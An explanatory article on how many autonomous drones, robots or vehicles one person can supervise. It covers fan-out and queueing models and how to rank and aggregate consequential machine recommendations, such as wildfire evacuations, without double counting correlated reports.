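# How many autonomous systems one person can supervise, and how consequential recommendations are prioritised

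## What an operator of many autonomous systems does

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task for some time without a person steering it, such as a drone that holds its position over a forest, a driverless taxi, a warehouse robot or a software agent that sorts security alerts. Human factors engineering, the study of how people and equipment work together, examines how many of these systems one person can supervise before performance becomes unacceptable. It also examines which proposals should reach the responsible person first, and with what evidence, when the systems propose actions that could cost lives, such as an evacuation.

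Under US civil aviation rules, a person may fly, command or act as visual observer for only one small drone at a time unless they hold a waiver, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on software agents for engineering and operations. Supervising a large fleet requires a different kind of work. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes operators of ground and air vehicles moving from control to monitoring, where the hard part is staying aware during rare but dangerous hazards.

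### Direct control and supervisory control

Under direct control, a person makes continuous corrections. A drone pilot sees the aircraft sink, pushes the stick, sees it climb and eases off. Engineers call this cycle of measuring and correcting a control loop. Airline pilots once flew this way for most of a flight. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes how automated systems took over nearly all of that work except take-off and, usually, landing. Pilots now enter target headings, altitudes and routes, and watch how the aircraft follows them.

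This newer arrangement is called supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, defines the term in a strict and a broad sense. In the strict sense, a person sets the starting conditions, adjusts them now and then and receives information, while a computer closes the loop through its own sensors and actuators. For example, a drone instructed to hold 120 metres measures its own height and corrects for gusts. In the broad sense, the computer only turns a simple command into detailed motor commands, or condenses raw data into a display, and may not check the outcome. The two can look the same to the supervisor, who sees and acts through the computer either way. The difference matters to someone in charge of 60 vehicles, because only a vehicle that closes its own loop can safely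 go without attention for a while.

Sheridan and Hennessy divide the machinery into two levels, with one computer that deals with the human and many simpler controllers below it that deal with the physical tasks. This lets one supervisor serve many controllers, much as a manager gives staff general directions and receives summaries from them. Later researchers used the term "fan-out" for the predicted number of robots that one operator can serve in turn.

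The arrangement has a price. The supervisor cannot be aware of every event at once, and may be unable to weigh all the relevant factors even with all the information to hand. Sheridan and Hennessy therefore want the computer to do four things:

1. provide the information that a decision needs, and no more
2. present it in the most understandable form
3. alert the supervisor to conditions that may need attention, such as failures
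4. suggest courses of action, or at least lay out the likely results of the alternatives

Machine recommendations come into the job with the fourth item.

An operator who supervises many autonomous systems may still sometimes control one directly. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) describes shore centres for autonomous ships in which an operator may monitor, give instructions to the whole fleet (strategic control), influence the decisions of one ship's automation (tactical control) or operate a ship's functions remotely (direct control). *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone interface that similarly offers automatic inspection, route editing and manual flight. The operator can fly only one drone manually at a time, while the others carry on by themselves, hold position or return home. Anyone who designs a system of this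 kind has to decide what the rest of the fleet does while its supervisor is busy.

### The supervisor's tasks

Sheridan's account of the job has five steps, and Olson gives each a cockpit example:

1. Plan: after a clearance from air traffic control, the crew works out which autopilot mode and which inputs will carry it out.
2. Instruct: a pilot enters the targets.
3. Monitor: the pilot checks the displays to see whether the aircraft is doing what the crew expected, and trims small deviations.
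4. Intervene: the pilot steps in when the task is complete, the machine requests help or its behaviour is wrong.
5. Learn: the crew takes lessons from the episode into the next plan.

The operator alternates between monitoring and small adjustments within moments, moves more slowly from an intervention back to new instructions, and changes the plans over a long period through learning. Mistakes can therefore surface late. Olson points out that a navigation entry made before the aircraft taxis may have no effect until many hours into the flight. In a fleet, one wrong instruction can also go to every vehicle at once.

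Sheridan's short essay *Automation* lists six functions, adding the diagnosis of problems between monitoring and intervening. This addition matters for fleets because an operator who notices that a drone has stopped moving still has to find out whether it has a flat battery, has lost its link or is sensibly waiting for another aircraft to pass. Finding the cause may take much longer than fixing the problem.

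Neither list includes authorising as a separate task. In the classic arrangement, the supervisor sets a goal and gives the computer blanket permission to react to new information while pursuing it. Approval becomes a separate task when a machine proposes something beyond that permission, for example when fire-detection software recommends evacuating homes. *GURU* leaves authorisation, mission intent, constraints and exceptions to the human when a team of aircraft handles its own motion and coordination.

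### A wildfire watch

In an invented example, one operator runs a wildfire watch over wooded hills with 60 drones. Forty are sensing drones, which look for smoke and hot ground with ordinary and thermal cameras. The other 20 are relay drones, which carry radio traffic between the sensing drones, the ground crews and the control room wherever a hill blocks the direct path. All 60 fly themselves, avoid one another and return to charge. Software in the control room combines their reports and displays recommendations on the operator's screen.

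Most of the recommendations are routine, such as moving a relay 300 metres to strengthen a weak link or taking a second look at a warm patch that is probably a sunlit rock. A few are consequential, such as sending a crew to a hot spot or evacuating a village. The operator may approve drone movements without anyone else's approval, but the rules in force determine whether the operator may also dispatch crews or order an evacuation. Even if only an incident commander has that power, the operator still has to spend time examining the recommendation and its evidence before passing it on.

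### Span, workload and awareness

Supervisory span is the number of autonomous systems one person can supervise while performance stays above a stated standard. If the standard is to view every part of the forest every 15 minutes, and the operator can meet it with 60 drones but not with 70, the span is between 60 and 70. A span means very little without its standard, because the same operator might manage 60 drones by the coverage standard but only 20 if the standard is to make a sound decision on every evacuation recommendation within five minutes.

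Workload is the demand a task places on a person. Researchers measure it by self-report, physiology (such as heart rate) or performance. Hart and Staveland, who developed the widely used NASA Task Load Index questionnaire, treat workload as the burden on a human operator of reaching a particular level of performance, so their definition centres on the person rather than the task. Two operators may keep the same 60 drones in place equally well while one has attention to spare and the other is close to the limit. Good performance when little is happening therefore doesn't show how much more either could handle if a fire started.

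Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The human factors researcher Mica Endsley formally defined the concept in a 1995 paper, according to *Situational Awareness*, an introduction from the engineering association IEEE. An operator with full awareness sees that a relay drone's battery is low, understands that this drone carries a fire crew's radio link, and anticipates that the crew will lose contact in about ten minutes. An operator can also reach one level without the next. On a screen with 60 battery readings, they can see the low one but miss what it means.

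### Consent and exception

*Automation Management Strategies*, a survey of airline pilots, defines management by consent as an arrangement in which the automation cannot act without the pilot's explicit approval. The Airbus A320, an early example in airliners, does not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until a pilot enables it. Under management by exception, the system acts unless a person objects in time. For example, a relay drone might move 30 seconds after its notice appears on the screen unless the operator stops it.

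When a busy operator falls behind under consent, drones hover while their requests wait. Under exception, the drones keep moving, but some of their actions go ahead without anyone having looked at them. Exception therefore seems better for actions that are easy to undo, and consent for grave ones. This rule does not work when a grave action is also urgent. If a fire is 20 minutes from a village and the person who can approve an evacuation does not answer, waiting for consent leaves the villagers in danger.

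### Two demands on attention

The wildfire operator has two quite different kinds of work. One is keeping many low-consequence vehicles working, by replacing a drone that has lost its camera, clearing a blocked route or approving a relay move. Each job is short, and a delay of a minute or two usually does little harm. The total workload grows roughly with the number of vehicles and how often each needs help.

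The other kind of work is judging a few consequential recommendations. The operator may have to compare thermal images, check whether two reports describe the same fire, look at the wind and ask whether the only road out is open. How much of this work there is depends mainly on what the fire is doing. Ten more sensing drones over an empty valley may not add any evacuation decisions. Extra sensors can add to the work by producing more detections and more conflicting reports, but the number 60 is still a poor measure of how hard it is.

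The two tasks compete for the same operator's attention. While the operator spends ten minutes on the evacuation of a village, requests from the drones accumulate, and each prompt about a weak link may make the operator lose their train of thought and have to reconstruct it.

### What makes a recommendation consequential

A consequential recommendation is a machine's proposal for an action whose error would be grave or hard to reverse. Four things determine the consequence: how severe the harm would be, whether anyone could reverse it, how much time there is to decide, and who would bear the harm. For the wildfire watch, with invented but plausible values:

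| Recommendation | Harm from a wrong decision | Reversible? | Time to decide | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a relay to strengthen a sensor's link | Brief gap in the pictures | Yes, within minutes | Several minutes | Hardly anyone |
| Move the relay that carries an evacuation's radio link | Drivers and crews lose contact | The drone can return; missed warnings are gone | A minute or two | Residents and crews |
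| Send a crew to a hot spot | Injury, or a worse fire without a crew | Yes, until fire cuts the road | Perhaps half an hour | The crew, and people near the other fire |
| Evacuate a village | Deaths if the order comes late; accidents and lost trust if it was needless | Only in part | Depends on wind and road | Residents |

The first two rows concern the same type of drone and the same movement, but the consequences differ because they depend on the circumstances. A fixed label on the drone ("relay: low priority") would not show that moving it matters more when an evacuation depends on its link. An operator may also miss this unless the display shows who relies on the drone.

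Refusing a recommendation can do as much harm as approving one. Rejecting a correct evacuation recommendation, or leaving it unread, may be the worst mistake an operator can make during a watch. A short deadline makes delay more harmful and leaves less time to check the evidence. The four factors do not by themselves rank recommendations by urgency, so designers build ranking rules into these systems.

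### Monitoring, answering and authorising

A person can monitor an autonomous system, answer its requests, or hold authority over its actions. Research on driverless vehicles separates the first two most clearly. In *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, Wolf, Krauss and colleagues (2025) assigned control-centre tasks from 21 earlier works to two roles. The fleet manager watches many vehicles or the whole fleet, handles routes, schedules and charging, and prioritises the vehicles' requests, but makes no safety-critical decisions. A remote operator makes those decisions, working with one vehicle at a time. The remote operator may classify an object that the car's software could not identify, approve or reject a manoeuvre the software proposes, or drive the car remotely.

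One person can be both fleet manager and remote operator, particularly in a small fleet, and a fleet manager who takes over a vehicle becomes its remote operator. But Wolf and colleagues cite an argument by Dix and others that nobody can support one vehicle and oversee a fleet at the same time, because building awareness of the situation demands too much. Wolf and colleagues are unsure about brief interventions, such as bringing a car to a safe halt. A fleet manager would have time to do this, but may know too little about the street around the car to judge whether stopping there is wise.

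Authority is separate from monitoring the systems and answering queries, because it comes from law or an organisation's rules. An authorised person has the formal power to approve or refuse a given kind of action. On the wildfire watch, the incident commander could have the power to order an evacuation without ever looking at the drone map. An assistant without that power could follow all 60 drones on the map and answer a query by marking a warm patch as a rock.

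Published ratios of machines to people often mix these jobs. Suppose a company runs 600 driverless cars with four fleet managers, 12 remote operators and one duty manager who alone may suspend the service. It could correctly report 150 cars per person, or 50, or 600, or about 35 if it counts all 17 staff. Each remote operator handles one car at a time, so the ratio of 50 to 1 mostly reflects how seldom the cars need help and how long each case takes. Similarly, the 60 to 1 ratio on the wildfire watch describes the monitoring and doesn't measure how many recommendations need an answer in an hour. For an evacuation, the figure that matters is how many such decisions reach the commander at once, however many drones are in the air.

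## Models of how many vehicles one operator can serve

The simplest models predict an operator's limit from two lengths of time. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance falls below a set level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring one vehicle back to acceptable performance. Suppose a robot can work alone for ten minutes and then needs one minute of help. The operator has ten free minutes between visits to it, enough to give ten other robots a minute each, so one person can serve 11 of these robots in turn. In general:

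fan-out = (neglect time / interaction time) + 1

The ratio counts the other robots that fit into one robot's neglect time, and the 1 is the original robot.

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived the equation from the share of a person's time that one robot takes up, which they called robot attention demand:

robot attention demand = interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time)

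In the example, the attention demand is 1/11, or about 9%, so eleven such robots fill the operator's time. Fan-out is therefore one divided by the attention demand. Driving a car has an attention demand close to 1 because the driver can hardly look away, so the fan-out is about one car.

Fan-out depends heavily on the "set level" in the definition of neglect time. Olsen and Goodrich described a robot's effectiveness as a curve that falls with the time since someone last attended to it. Neglect time ends where the curve crosses the lowest acceptable effectiveness, so a designer who demands better performance gets a smaller fan-out from the same robot. Neglect time can also rise because a robot performs worse. A robot that moves at half speed takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so it can wait longer for help, but it also takes longer to reach its target.

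Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, treat the equation as an upper bound that rests on several assumptions:

- The robots are alike, with the same neglect and interaction times.
- They are independent, meaning that no robot can do another's job or affect another's performance.
- The operator serves one robot at a time.
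- The operator notices every robot that needs help, and no two need it at once.

Most of these assumptions don't hold for the wildfire fleet. Suppose each sensing drone needs 30 seconds of attention every 40 minutes, and each relay needs the same every two hours. A fleet of only sensing drones would have a fan-out of 80, and a fleet of only relays 240, but neither figure applies to a mixture. For mixed teams, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to serve the rest of the team. Serving all 60 drones once takes 30 minutes, so the wildfire fleet passes. But the test still applies only if the drones are independent, and a sensing drone can't send its pictures if its relay has failed.

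### Activity time

Neglect time was hard to measure. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) first placed simulated robots at random in a maze, gave them random goals and timed how long they ran before getting stuck. The robots ran much longer in these tests than they did when people were in charge. Videotapes showed that operators redirected a robot early when they saw a dead end ahead. Operators also gave the robots short, easy goals because they didn't trust them to solve small problems.

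The researchers therefore switched to activity time, which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Their equation is:

fan-out = activity time / interaction time

Activity time includes any part of the interaction during which the robot keeps working. If the robot works throughout the interaction, activity time equals neglect time plus interaction time, and the equation reduces to the earlier one. If the robot stands still while the operator helps it, the result is one robot fewer. In the ten-minute example that gives 10 instead of 11, because one of the 11 robots is always standing still.

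Interaction time is hard to measure because most of it passes in the operator's head. Olsen and Wood divide it into four parts: checking all the robots and choosing one, recalling that robot's situation, solving its problem, and entering the command. Only the last is easy to time, so they measured activity time and fan-out instead. To measure fan-out, they gave people more robots than anyone could use, counted at regular intervals how many were active, and took the average. They then divided activity time by fan-out to get what they called interaction effort. If the equation was right, interaction effort should depend on the interface and not on how intelligent the robots were.

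The researchers tried three types of simulated robot. The simple type stopped at the first obstacle. The bouncing type deflected off obstacles but got stuck in dead ends, and the planning type could see nearby obstacles and find a way round them. In early trials, some of the students who were paid to take part made little effort, so the researchers held races with cash prizes. Groups of eight people each used 18 robots to find ten targets in a maze that stayed hidden until a robot explored it.

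| Robot type | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Effort | Fan-out, 22% obstacles | Effort | Fan-out, 35% obstacles with scrolling | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 3.06 | 1.84 | 2.88 | 1.12 | 4.48 |
| Bouncing | 2.94 | 2.77 | 3.36 | 3.38 | 2.47 | 3.47 |
| Planning | 5.11 | 2.88 | 9.09 | 2.69 | 3.97 | 3.63 |

When people didn't have to scroll, the planning robots had more than three times the fan-out of the simple ones, and the effort did not differ by a statistically significant amount between types. A lower screen resolution that forced people to scroll raised the effort by 25% to 46%, as expected from a worse interface. But the simple robots now needed more effort than the others, which the equation doesn't predict. Olsen and Wood noticed that when fan-out was barely above one, people spent nearly all their time entering commands for a single robot and did very little planning.

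A fourth race varied the robots' speed. As the bouncing robots became five times faster, their fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62, and the effort fell from 3.51 to 2.53. The effort probably fell because an operator with fewer active robots spends less time checking and switching between them. The equation, however, treats interaction time as fixed. If interaction time grows with the fleet, a designer who measures it on one robot and divides by it will overestimate fan-out.

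The test is also partly circular. By Little's law, a standard result in queueing theory, the average number of active robots equals the rate at which robots start an activity multiplied by the average length of an activity. Dividing that length by the average number of active robots therefore gives the average time between commands, whatever the operator was thinking about. In the races, people issued commands at about the same pace to clever and simple robots, which supports the idea that the interface sets the pace but doesn't independently measure how long an interaction takes.

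Designers still use the equation; Xu and colleagues, for example, used it to choose fleet sizes for their study of drone pilots. In pilot tests, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Half of these interactions were take-offs after charging, which took about five seconds each. The other half were route changes, which took about 51 seconds, or spells of manual control, which took about 38 seconds. Those figures imply a fan-out of about nine to 12 drones, depending on the mix of route changes and manual control.

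### Neglect curves

Crandall and colleagues wanted to predict how well a team would perform from measurements of people who weren't yet managing one. They measured how a robot's performance falls over time while the operator neglects it, and how it recovers once the operator returns. Recovery lags because the operator spends the first few seconds working out what the robot is doing. The robot's performance may keep falling during that time, so the operator has to return somewhat before it reaches the lowest acceptable level.

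To obtain the curves, the researchers had 40 students guide simulated robots through mazes. When a student finished with a robot, the software locked it for a set period of 5 to 60 seconds, during which the student guided a second robot or did two-digit arithmetic. The students controlled the robots in three ways: steering with a joystick, telling the robot what to do at the next junction, and setting a series of waypoints. After 30 seconds of neglect, a robot following waypoints was still working at about 40% of capacity, while robots under the other two schemes were at or close to zero. A joystick-controlled robot needed almost constant attention to average even 30% of capacity.

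A smaller study with a real robot in a condemned building gave a less clear result. Eight people guided the robot and played Tetris during the neglect periods. Performance again fell less under neglect with waypoints, but it reached a higher level with junction-by-junction instructions while the operator was attending. The robot had only a rough estimate of its own position, so points on the operator's map didn't always match the right places in the building. Neglect times measured in a simulator may therefore be too long for real vehicles.

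The researchers then used curves from 13 people to predict how 24 other people would perform with three robots each. In simple mazes, the predicted and observed completion times were close. In complex mazes with the less autonomous robots, people finished sooner than predicted. Any robot could collect any goal, so the operators stationed robots in different areas and ignored those with no goal nearby. The model assumed that the robots were independent of one another, so it did not account for the benefit of this strategy. The predicted order of the teams was still almost exactly right, which suggests that the curves are better for comparing designs than for setting a staffing number. Crandall (2009) later described neglect time and interaction time as informative but insufficient on their own.

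### Waiting for the operator

In the basic equation, the operator arrives as soon as a vehicle needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that vehicles spend waiting:

- Interaction wait is the time the operator takes to solve a vehicle's problem and send the solution. Interaction time already includes it.
- Reorientation is the part of the interaction wait in which the operator rebuilds a mental picture of the vehicle's situation after working on something else.
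- Queueing wait builds up while the operator is busy with another vehicle.
- Loss of situation awareness causes a wait when a vehicle needs help and the operator hasn't noticed.

The last two lengthen the time between a vehicle's need and its recovery, so they go into the denominator:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + queueing wait + unnoticed wait) + 1

If a robot works alone for ten minutes and then needs one minute of help, one added minute of waiting cuts the fan-out from 11 to 6.

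In their experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission against enemy air defences. Each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13. The researchers also compared four levels of automation, with three people at each level. One group saw the schedule as a table of text, and another saw it as a graphical timeline. For a third group, the computer also flagged upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes. The last group worked under management by exception, in which the computer armed and fired weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

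Interaction waits averaged 81.5 seconds and queueing waits averaged 35 seconds. Waits caused by loss of awareness, when an operator failed to notice a problem, averaged 263.7 seconds. They made up 63% of waiting time in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. In the harder sessions, including the waits reduced the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the automation. Cummings and Mitchell calculated this reduction for all the waits together, but loss of awareness probably caused most of it because it caused most of the waiting. They could not measure reorientation separately because cursor movements showed which aircraft an operator was dealing with, but not when the operator had reoriented.

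The reduction was smallest under management by exception but was still 36%, so automatic execution did not stop operators from overlooking aircraft. The group with recommendations performed poorly in the harder sessions. When they had no other task, they became absorbed in following the computer's suggestions for smoothing the schedule, missed aircraft that needed help, and then faced long queues late in the session. The computer's advice solved one conflict at a time and sometimes created another. Even sensible optional recommendations can therefore reduce an operator's capacity, because considering them takes time.

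The exact percentages deserve little weight because there were only three people at each level. Cummings and Mitchell did find that the group with recommendations could not effectively control even four aircraft in the harder sessions. Unlike the original equation, the revised one reflected this. But every session used four aircraft, so the reductions were calculated from measured waits, and the experiment did not test how performance changes as the fleet grows.

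*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reports a result that appears to conflict with this. In its mathematical analysis and simulations, the largest useful team was always at least as large as the fan-out estimate. One likely explanation is that neglect and interaction times vary, so even an operator with a full team sometimes has nothing to do and can attend to an extra robot. That robot adds some output but at other times has to wait for the operator. A fleet manager who wants to cover the most ground might accept the waiting, but someone who needs every vehicle to stay above a minimum standard could not.

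### How long the operator thinks a robot will run

*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) builds a new model around a problem revealed in the maze trials, when operators interrupted their robots early. Neglect time mixes how long a robot can work by itself with how long a human estimates it can. In the model, the robot's ability sets an upper bound, the potential fan-out. The actual fan-out falls further below this bound as the gap between the robot's ability and the human's estimate widens.

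Underestimating or overestimating how long a robot can run without help can reduce the number an operator keeps working. The robot in the earlier example can run for ten minutes and needs one minute of help, during which it is assumed to stand still. An operator who expects it to run for only four minutes returns too soon and can keep just four robots working while serving a fifth. An operator with 11 robots who expects each to run for 20 minutes returns too late, so each robot works for ten minutes out of every 21 and on average only about five are working. Both operators get about half of what the robots could do, although the first is fully occupied and the second has time to spare.

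Testing such a model requires a record of what the operator believes, which earlier experiments lacked. To collect one, Perkins, Sevil and Johnson (2025), in *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed*, built a computer game modelled on an escape room. A player sends robots to find keys and open a series of locks before time runs out. Each time the player interacts with a robot, they estimate how long it will work alone, and the estimate starts a countdown timer. The player cannot watch the robots continuously and sees only their projected paths. In the simpler version of the game, the software can use each robot's speed and travel distance to calculate how long it will actually run. It also counts the active robots every second, so the designers can directly compare the player's belief, the robot's ability and the achieved fan-out.

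In the validation study for *Fan-Out Revisited*, the two most common older models overestimated the fan-out that people achieved, and the new model was more accurate. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) reports the same ordering in a new test setting with uncertainty from the environment, the robots and their interactions with people. After a correction for measurement error, only the new model's predictions stayed bounded. Perkins's dissertation, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), covers three experiments and concludes that capacity depends on how well the operator's attention matches the robots' ability, not on autonomy alone.

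A company could pay for drones that run twice as long unattended and gain nothing if its operators, like those in the laboratory, keep checking them at the old interval. Showing operators a reliable countdown for each drone might be a cheaper improvement.

### The wildfire watch as a queue

Utilisation is the share of the operator's time that incoming work takes up. It is easier to apply to a mixed fleet than fan-out, because the shares for different vehicles simply add up. On the wildfire watch:

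- The 40 sensing drones each need 30 seconds every 40 minutes, or 30 minutes of work an hour in total. That is 50% of the operator's time.
- The 20 relays each need 30 seconds every two hours, or five minutes an hour in total, which is about 8%.

The 60 drones therefore take up about 58% of the operator's time. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on teaching robots new skills with occasional human help, uses the same arithmetic to estimate how much of one operator's time ten robots would take if they practised at once. The estimates, based on measurements of a single robot on four tasks, ranged from 8.5% to 30.8%.

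Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. The wildfire operator is busy 58% of the time, but that doesn't include examining consequential recommendations. If each takes ten minutes, three in an hour add 50% and bring the total to about 108%, with the same number of drones. The operator then receives about 65 minutes of work every hour and falls further behind for as long as this continues.

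Trouble starts well before 100%, because requests don't arrive at convenient intervals. *Cooperating Robots for Search and Rescue* (2006) distinguishes the average demand on an operator's attention from the simultaneous demands that create bottlenecks. A standard queueing model, known as M/G/1, connects the two. The M means that requests arrive at random, the G allows any mixture of service times, and the 1 stands for a single server, here the operator. The average wait before the operator starts on a request is:

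mean wait = (arrival rate × mean of the squared service time) / (2 × (1 − utilisation))

If every drone request takes exactly 30 seconds, 70 requests an hour (0.0194 a second) give a utilisation of 58.3%. The mean wait is 0.0194 × 30² / (2 × (1 − 0.583)), or 17.5 / 0.834, which is 21 seconds. One consequential decision an hour, taking exactly ten minutes, adds 600² / 3,600 = 100 to the numerator and raises utilisation to 75%. The mean wait then becomes 117.5 / 0.5, or 235 seconds.

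| Work added each hour | Utilisation | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 21 seconds |
| 20 more drone requests | 75% | 45 seconds |
| One ten-minute decision | 75% | 3 minutes 55 seconds |
| Two ten-minute decisions | 92% | About 22 minutes |
| Three ten-minute decisions | 108% | Grows without limit |

One ten-minute decision takes as much of the operator's time as twenty more drone requests, but it produces a wait five times as long because the formula squares the service time. A long job is more likely to be under way when a new request arrives, and more requests collect behind it before it ends. Twenty extra requests an hour correspond to about 13 more sensing drones, so in this example one evacuation decision delays the fleet far more than 13 extra aircraft would. It also delays other consequential decisions, which wait in the same queue.

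The model simplifies the watch in several ways, most of which make it underestimate waits. It treats requests as unrelated, but a fire or a radio fault can leave many drones needing help at once, as happened with driverless taxis during a blackout in San Francisco. It leaves out breaks, unnoticed requests and the time to switch between tasks. It also assumes the operator takes requests in the order they arrive and finishes each one before starting another, although a sensible operator might interrupt a routine job for an evacuation.

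Two other simplifications work in the opposite direction. The formula assumes an endless supply of new requests, but a waiting drone does not send another, so an overloaded operator would have a growing number of idle drones, not an infinite queue. The averages also describe the long run. At 108%, the backlog grows by only about five minutes of work an hour beyond the usual ups and downs, so the operator might get through a short emergency and clear the queue afterwards.

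### Fleet size and control effort

In the wildfire calculation, doubling the number of drones doubles the routine work. This is true of some kinds of control but not others. Michael Lewis, who studies how people control teams of robots, and his collaborators classify tasks by how the operator's effort grows with the size of the team.

If one command covers the whole group, the operator's effort stays constant as the fleet grows. Telling the sensing drones to search the eastern valley takes about as long for 40 drones as for ten, provided that they divide the valley among themselves. Fan-out describes work where each vehicle needs its own attention, such as checking each drone's camera, so the effort grows in proportion to the number of vehicles.

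When an operator has to coordinate vehicles by hand, the work grows faster than the number of vehicles. If the software that positions the relays fails, the operator has to consider their positions together, because moving one relay may break its link to the next. Ten relays form 45 pairs and 20 form 190. Not every pair will matter, since distant relays don't affect each other, but doubling the number of relays can still much more than double the work.

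*Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* proposes that a commander give single commands to the entire robot team, operators instruct individual robots, and a coordinator handle robots that depend on one another. Operators can each have their own robots or work like a call centre, where whoever is free helps the next robot.

Group commands let one operator control very large fleets, but Perkins found that these commands reduce the operator's ability to monitor and direct individual robots.

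Adding vehicles can eventually reduce what the whole fleet achieves. Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues (2013), in *Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, used a review of earlier research to design a model in which each extra vehicle brings a smaller gain, until further vehicles bring a loss. Olsen and Wood wrote that this could happen because vehicles the operator doesn't need may still take up attention. The fan-out equation has no such turning point, because it describes only how many vehicles fit into the operator's time.

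Swarms, in which many simple robots adjust their movements to one another, can violate an even more basic assumption of the models above, that neglect is at best harmless. In slides for a conference talk, Sycara (2016) reported that delaying a new command can sometimes improve a swarm's performance, an effect she and her colleagues call neglect benevolence. For example, an operator might tell 30 drones to turn while they are still bunched together and spreading out into an even line. The turn may leave gaps that take longer to close than the line would have taken to form, so the operator would do better to let the swarm settle first. An operator with free time can therefore do harm by issuing commands too early, and a display that shows only which drones have waited longest could encourage this mistake.

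## Combining and ranking recommendations without losing the evidence

A display that ordered requests only by waiting time would also put a relay move ahead of a newer evacuation recommendation. To do better, the software in the control room has to work out which reports describe the same event, how likely that event is and what a delay would cost. On the wildfire watch, the path from raw reports to a decision has six steps:

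1. Remove duplicates, such as one image that arrived over two relay routes.
2. Group the reports that describe one event.
3. Estimate how probable the event is and how much harm could follow.
4. Rank the resulting recommendations.
5. Send each one to a person with the authority to approve or refuse it.
6. Record the decision and what happened afterwards.

The first two steps are aggregation, which combines several reports into one item for a person to judge. Many drones may photograph the same smoke, so aggregation saves the operator a lot of reading. But a mistake here affects every later step and is hard to notice in the finished item. In *A Disaster Response System based on Human-Agent Collectives*, Ramchurn, Huynh and colleagues (2016) describe software for emergency services that combines reports from the public and from official bodies. They point out that several reports of riots in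 neighbouring areas may all concern one riot, so responders who count them separately may send more people than they need. The opposite mistake is also possible, since software that merges two fires on either side of a ridge will propose one crew for both.

### Three drones and one reflection

Suppose three drones report smoke at the same place. A likelihood ratio measures how strong each report is as evidence: it is the probability of the report if there is a fire, divided by its probability if there isn't. Each report here has a likelihood ratio of 5. Before the reports, the odds of a fire at that place were 1 to 100. If the reports are independent, the operator can multiply:

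odds of a fire = 1/100 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 1.25

probability of a fire = 1.25 / (1 + 1.25) = 56%

Now suppose all three drones photographed the same reflection from a metal roof. Once the first drone had reported it, the other two were bound to do the same, so their reports add no evidence. The odds are 5/100, which is a probability of only about 5%.

Two matching reports can look the same whether they are independent or one copies the other. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that no rule based only on the reports can give the correct probability in both cases. If each source is right 70% of the time, the probability that the matching reports are right is 70% if one copies the other and about 85% if they are independent. Any single estimate is therefore wrong by at least seven percentage points in one of the two cases.

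Most groups of reports fall somewhere between copies and independent observations. For reports whose errors are all equally correlated, Bara gives a discount:

effective number of reports = m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

Here m is the number of reports and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.5, three reports provide as much evidence as 1.5 independent ones. Their combined likelihood ratio is 5 to the power 1.5, or about 11, which gives a 10% chance of fire. At that correlation, no number of drones can provide more evidence than two independent reports. The formula is exact only when errors are normally distributed and equally correlated, so it is a rough guide for real drones.

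Bara also measured the effect of double counting. A small language model estimated the revenue of fictional companies from short memos, and an aggregator combined between one and 32 estimates from a single memo. When the aggregator treated the estimates as independent, its 95% intervals contained the true value 94% of the time with one estimate but only 26% with 32. For an aggregator that accounted for the shared memo, the figure stayed at 85% or above. It still fell short of 95% because the model made similar mistakes each time it read the same memo, and correcting for this raised the figure to at least 94%.

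The drones could have the same problem even if they photograph a slope from different sides. They probably all run the same detection software, which may mistake dust for smoke in every picture, so their agreement could be much weaker evidence than it seems. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all 14 are wrong about once in 20 million cases. If the hidden variables that drive their errors have a correlation of 0.5, all 14 are wrong in about 1.5% of cases.

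*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than partial agreement if the agents' errors are more strongly correlated for bad proposals than for good ones. On the wildfire watch, low sun might cause false alarms on every camera at once, while real smoke is clear from some angles and faint from others. If all forty drones report smoke, the cause might therefore be the sun.

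### Finding the common source

There is good reason to identify duplicate reports by tracing where they came from rather than by looking for similar wording. In a deliberately artificial test, Bara gave groups of four reports either similar or dissimilar explanations, without changing the estimates. The change in wording altered the number of separate sources that the software inferred by 1.4 on average, while a real change from one source to four altered it by only 0.04.

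Robots can also duplicate evidence when they share estimates. *State Estimation* (2026) describes circular reasoning between two robots that take turns sending each other their estimates. Each treats the other's message as new, although it partly contains its own earlier estimate, so both can become more confident without observing anything. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, adds that measurements may be correlated because they rely on the same map or prior assumption. It recommends that, where possible, robots send the difference between their expected and actual measurements, because these differences are closer to independent than complete estimates are.

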